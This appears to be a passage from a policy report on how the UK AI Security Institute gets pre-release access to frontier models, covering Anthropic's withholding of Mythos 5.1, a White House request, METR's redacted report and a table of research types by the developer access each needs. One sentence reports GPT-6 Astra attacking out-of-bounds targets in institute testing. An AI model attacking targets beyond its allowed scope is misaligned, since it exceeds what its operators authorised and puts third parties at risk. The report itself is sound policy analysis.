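The British arrangements are also voluntary. The government's February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic mainly concerned the use of Claude in public services. In an accompanying statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. He did not name a model or say how early the institute would get access.

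Such promises have a mixed record. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Access then improved. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. Anthropic left the institute out less than three months later.

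### The model Anthropic withheld

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on subjects such as biology and hacking (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute to test before release. It had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

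Kelly (2026), citing a Financial Times story, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model so far, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether the institute had asked for the model.

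Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models. They had some reason to worry, because in June the Trump administration had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's previous models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and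 that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The report makes it seem more likely that Anthropic was following its own government's wishes than that it had lost interest in British testing. But it does not explain why the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, when the official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Perhaps American officials had already finished with Astra, or OpenAI had shared it before the request arrived.

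On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this, and that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

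Narayan has also told Reuters that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Such a law might make a reluctant company cooperate. It would have been less useful in September, when Anthropic would have had to choose between following the British law and following a White House request, and could have avoided the choice by not selling the model in Britain. The government is spending £1.6 billion on British AI firms and hardware, but that will not soon give the institute a domestic frontier model to test.

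Losing early access would also have affected some research far more than other research. From 1 September the institute could study Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but Fable's stronger safeguards would have blocked many hacking and biology tests, though not an experiment on political persuasion. British ministers had been telling the institute for 18 months to concentrate on security, the part of its portfolio that most depends on permission from American companies and, it turned out, the American government.

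### Do companies get the research they want?

A body that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to choose work they welcome, such as tests of safeguards, which give them free help. Companies have much less to gain from research that might show that a product makes people lonely or that they should not train the next model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect the centre to cause it serious trouble.

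There is little evidence that AI companies' influence has decided which subjects the British institute studies. The institute has published unwelcome results about nearly every kind of model, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on out-of-bounds targets. It has also studied people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Bias is the only subject that has clearly left its remit, and a minister removed it. Companies like security work, but ministers and intelligence agencies want it for their own reasons, so it would not need the companies' support to take up a large share of the portfolio.

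The companies' influence is easier to see in how deeply the institute can study a subject and in what it tells the public. Without details of the training, the institute can test whether a finished model deceives people but will struggle to find out why. Its 2025 trends report also left the models unnamed, which may have made companies more willing to take part, although the report does not give this as the reason.

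Evaluators given deeper access to a company may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted parts of METR's report. When a committee of MPs asked for the full version, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the details could help competitors. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Parliament received an estimate of the company's pace that no outside test could have produced, but it could not check all the evidence behind it.

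### Research that needs no permission

The need for a company's cooperation varies a great deal across the two portfolios.

| Research | What it needs from a developer |
|---|---|
| Hacking and biology tests of unreleased closed models | Early access with the safeguards off |
| Attacks on a closed model's safeguards | Permission to break the terms of service |
| Checks on whether written reasoning is reliable | Records of the model's reasoning |
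| Persuasion and emotional reliance | Ordinary access to released models |
| Tests of open-weight models | Nothing, once the weights are public |
| Alignment theory | Nothing |

If access alone decided what was studied, both bodies would have moved towards the bottom of this table. The American centre's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models fit that pattern, but its remit required them regardless of access. Access also cannot explain why the centre published so few other evaluations, because it had agreements with American developers throughout.

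Testing open-weight models is also a poor substitute for early access, because an institute that could test only those models would be warning the government about abilities that closed models had already had for months. It would at least be independent, and its results would still help defenders.

The British institute has kept up its security tests even though they depend on companies for access to models, probably because it needs early access to warn people before a release. It has also expanded its work on alignment theory, which developers cannot stop by withholding models. That work depends instead on keeping a few scarce theorists on government salaries.
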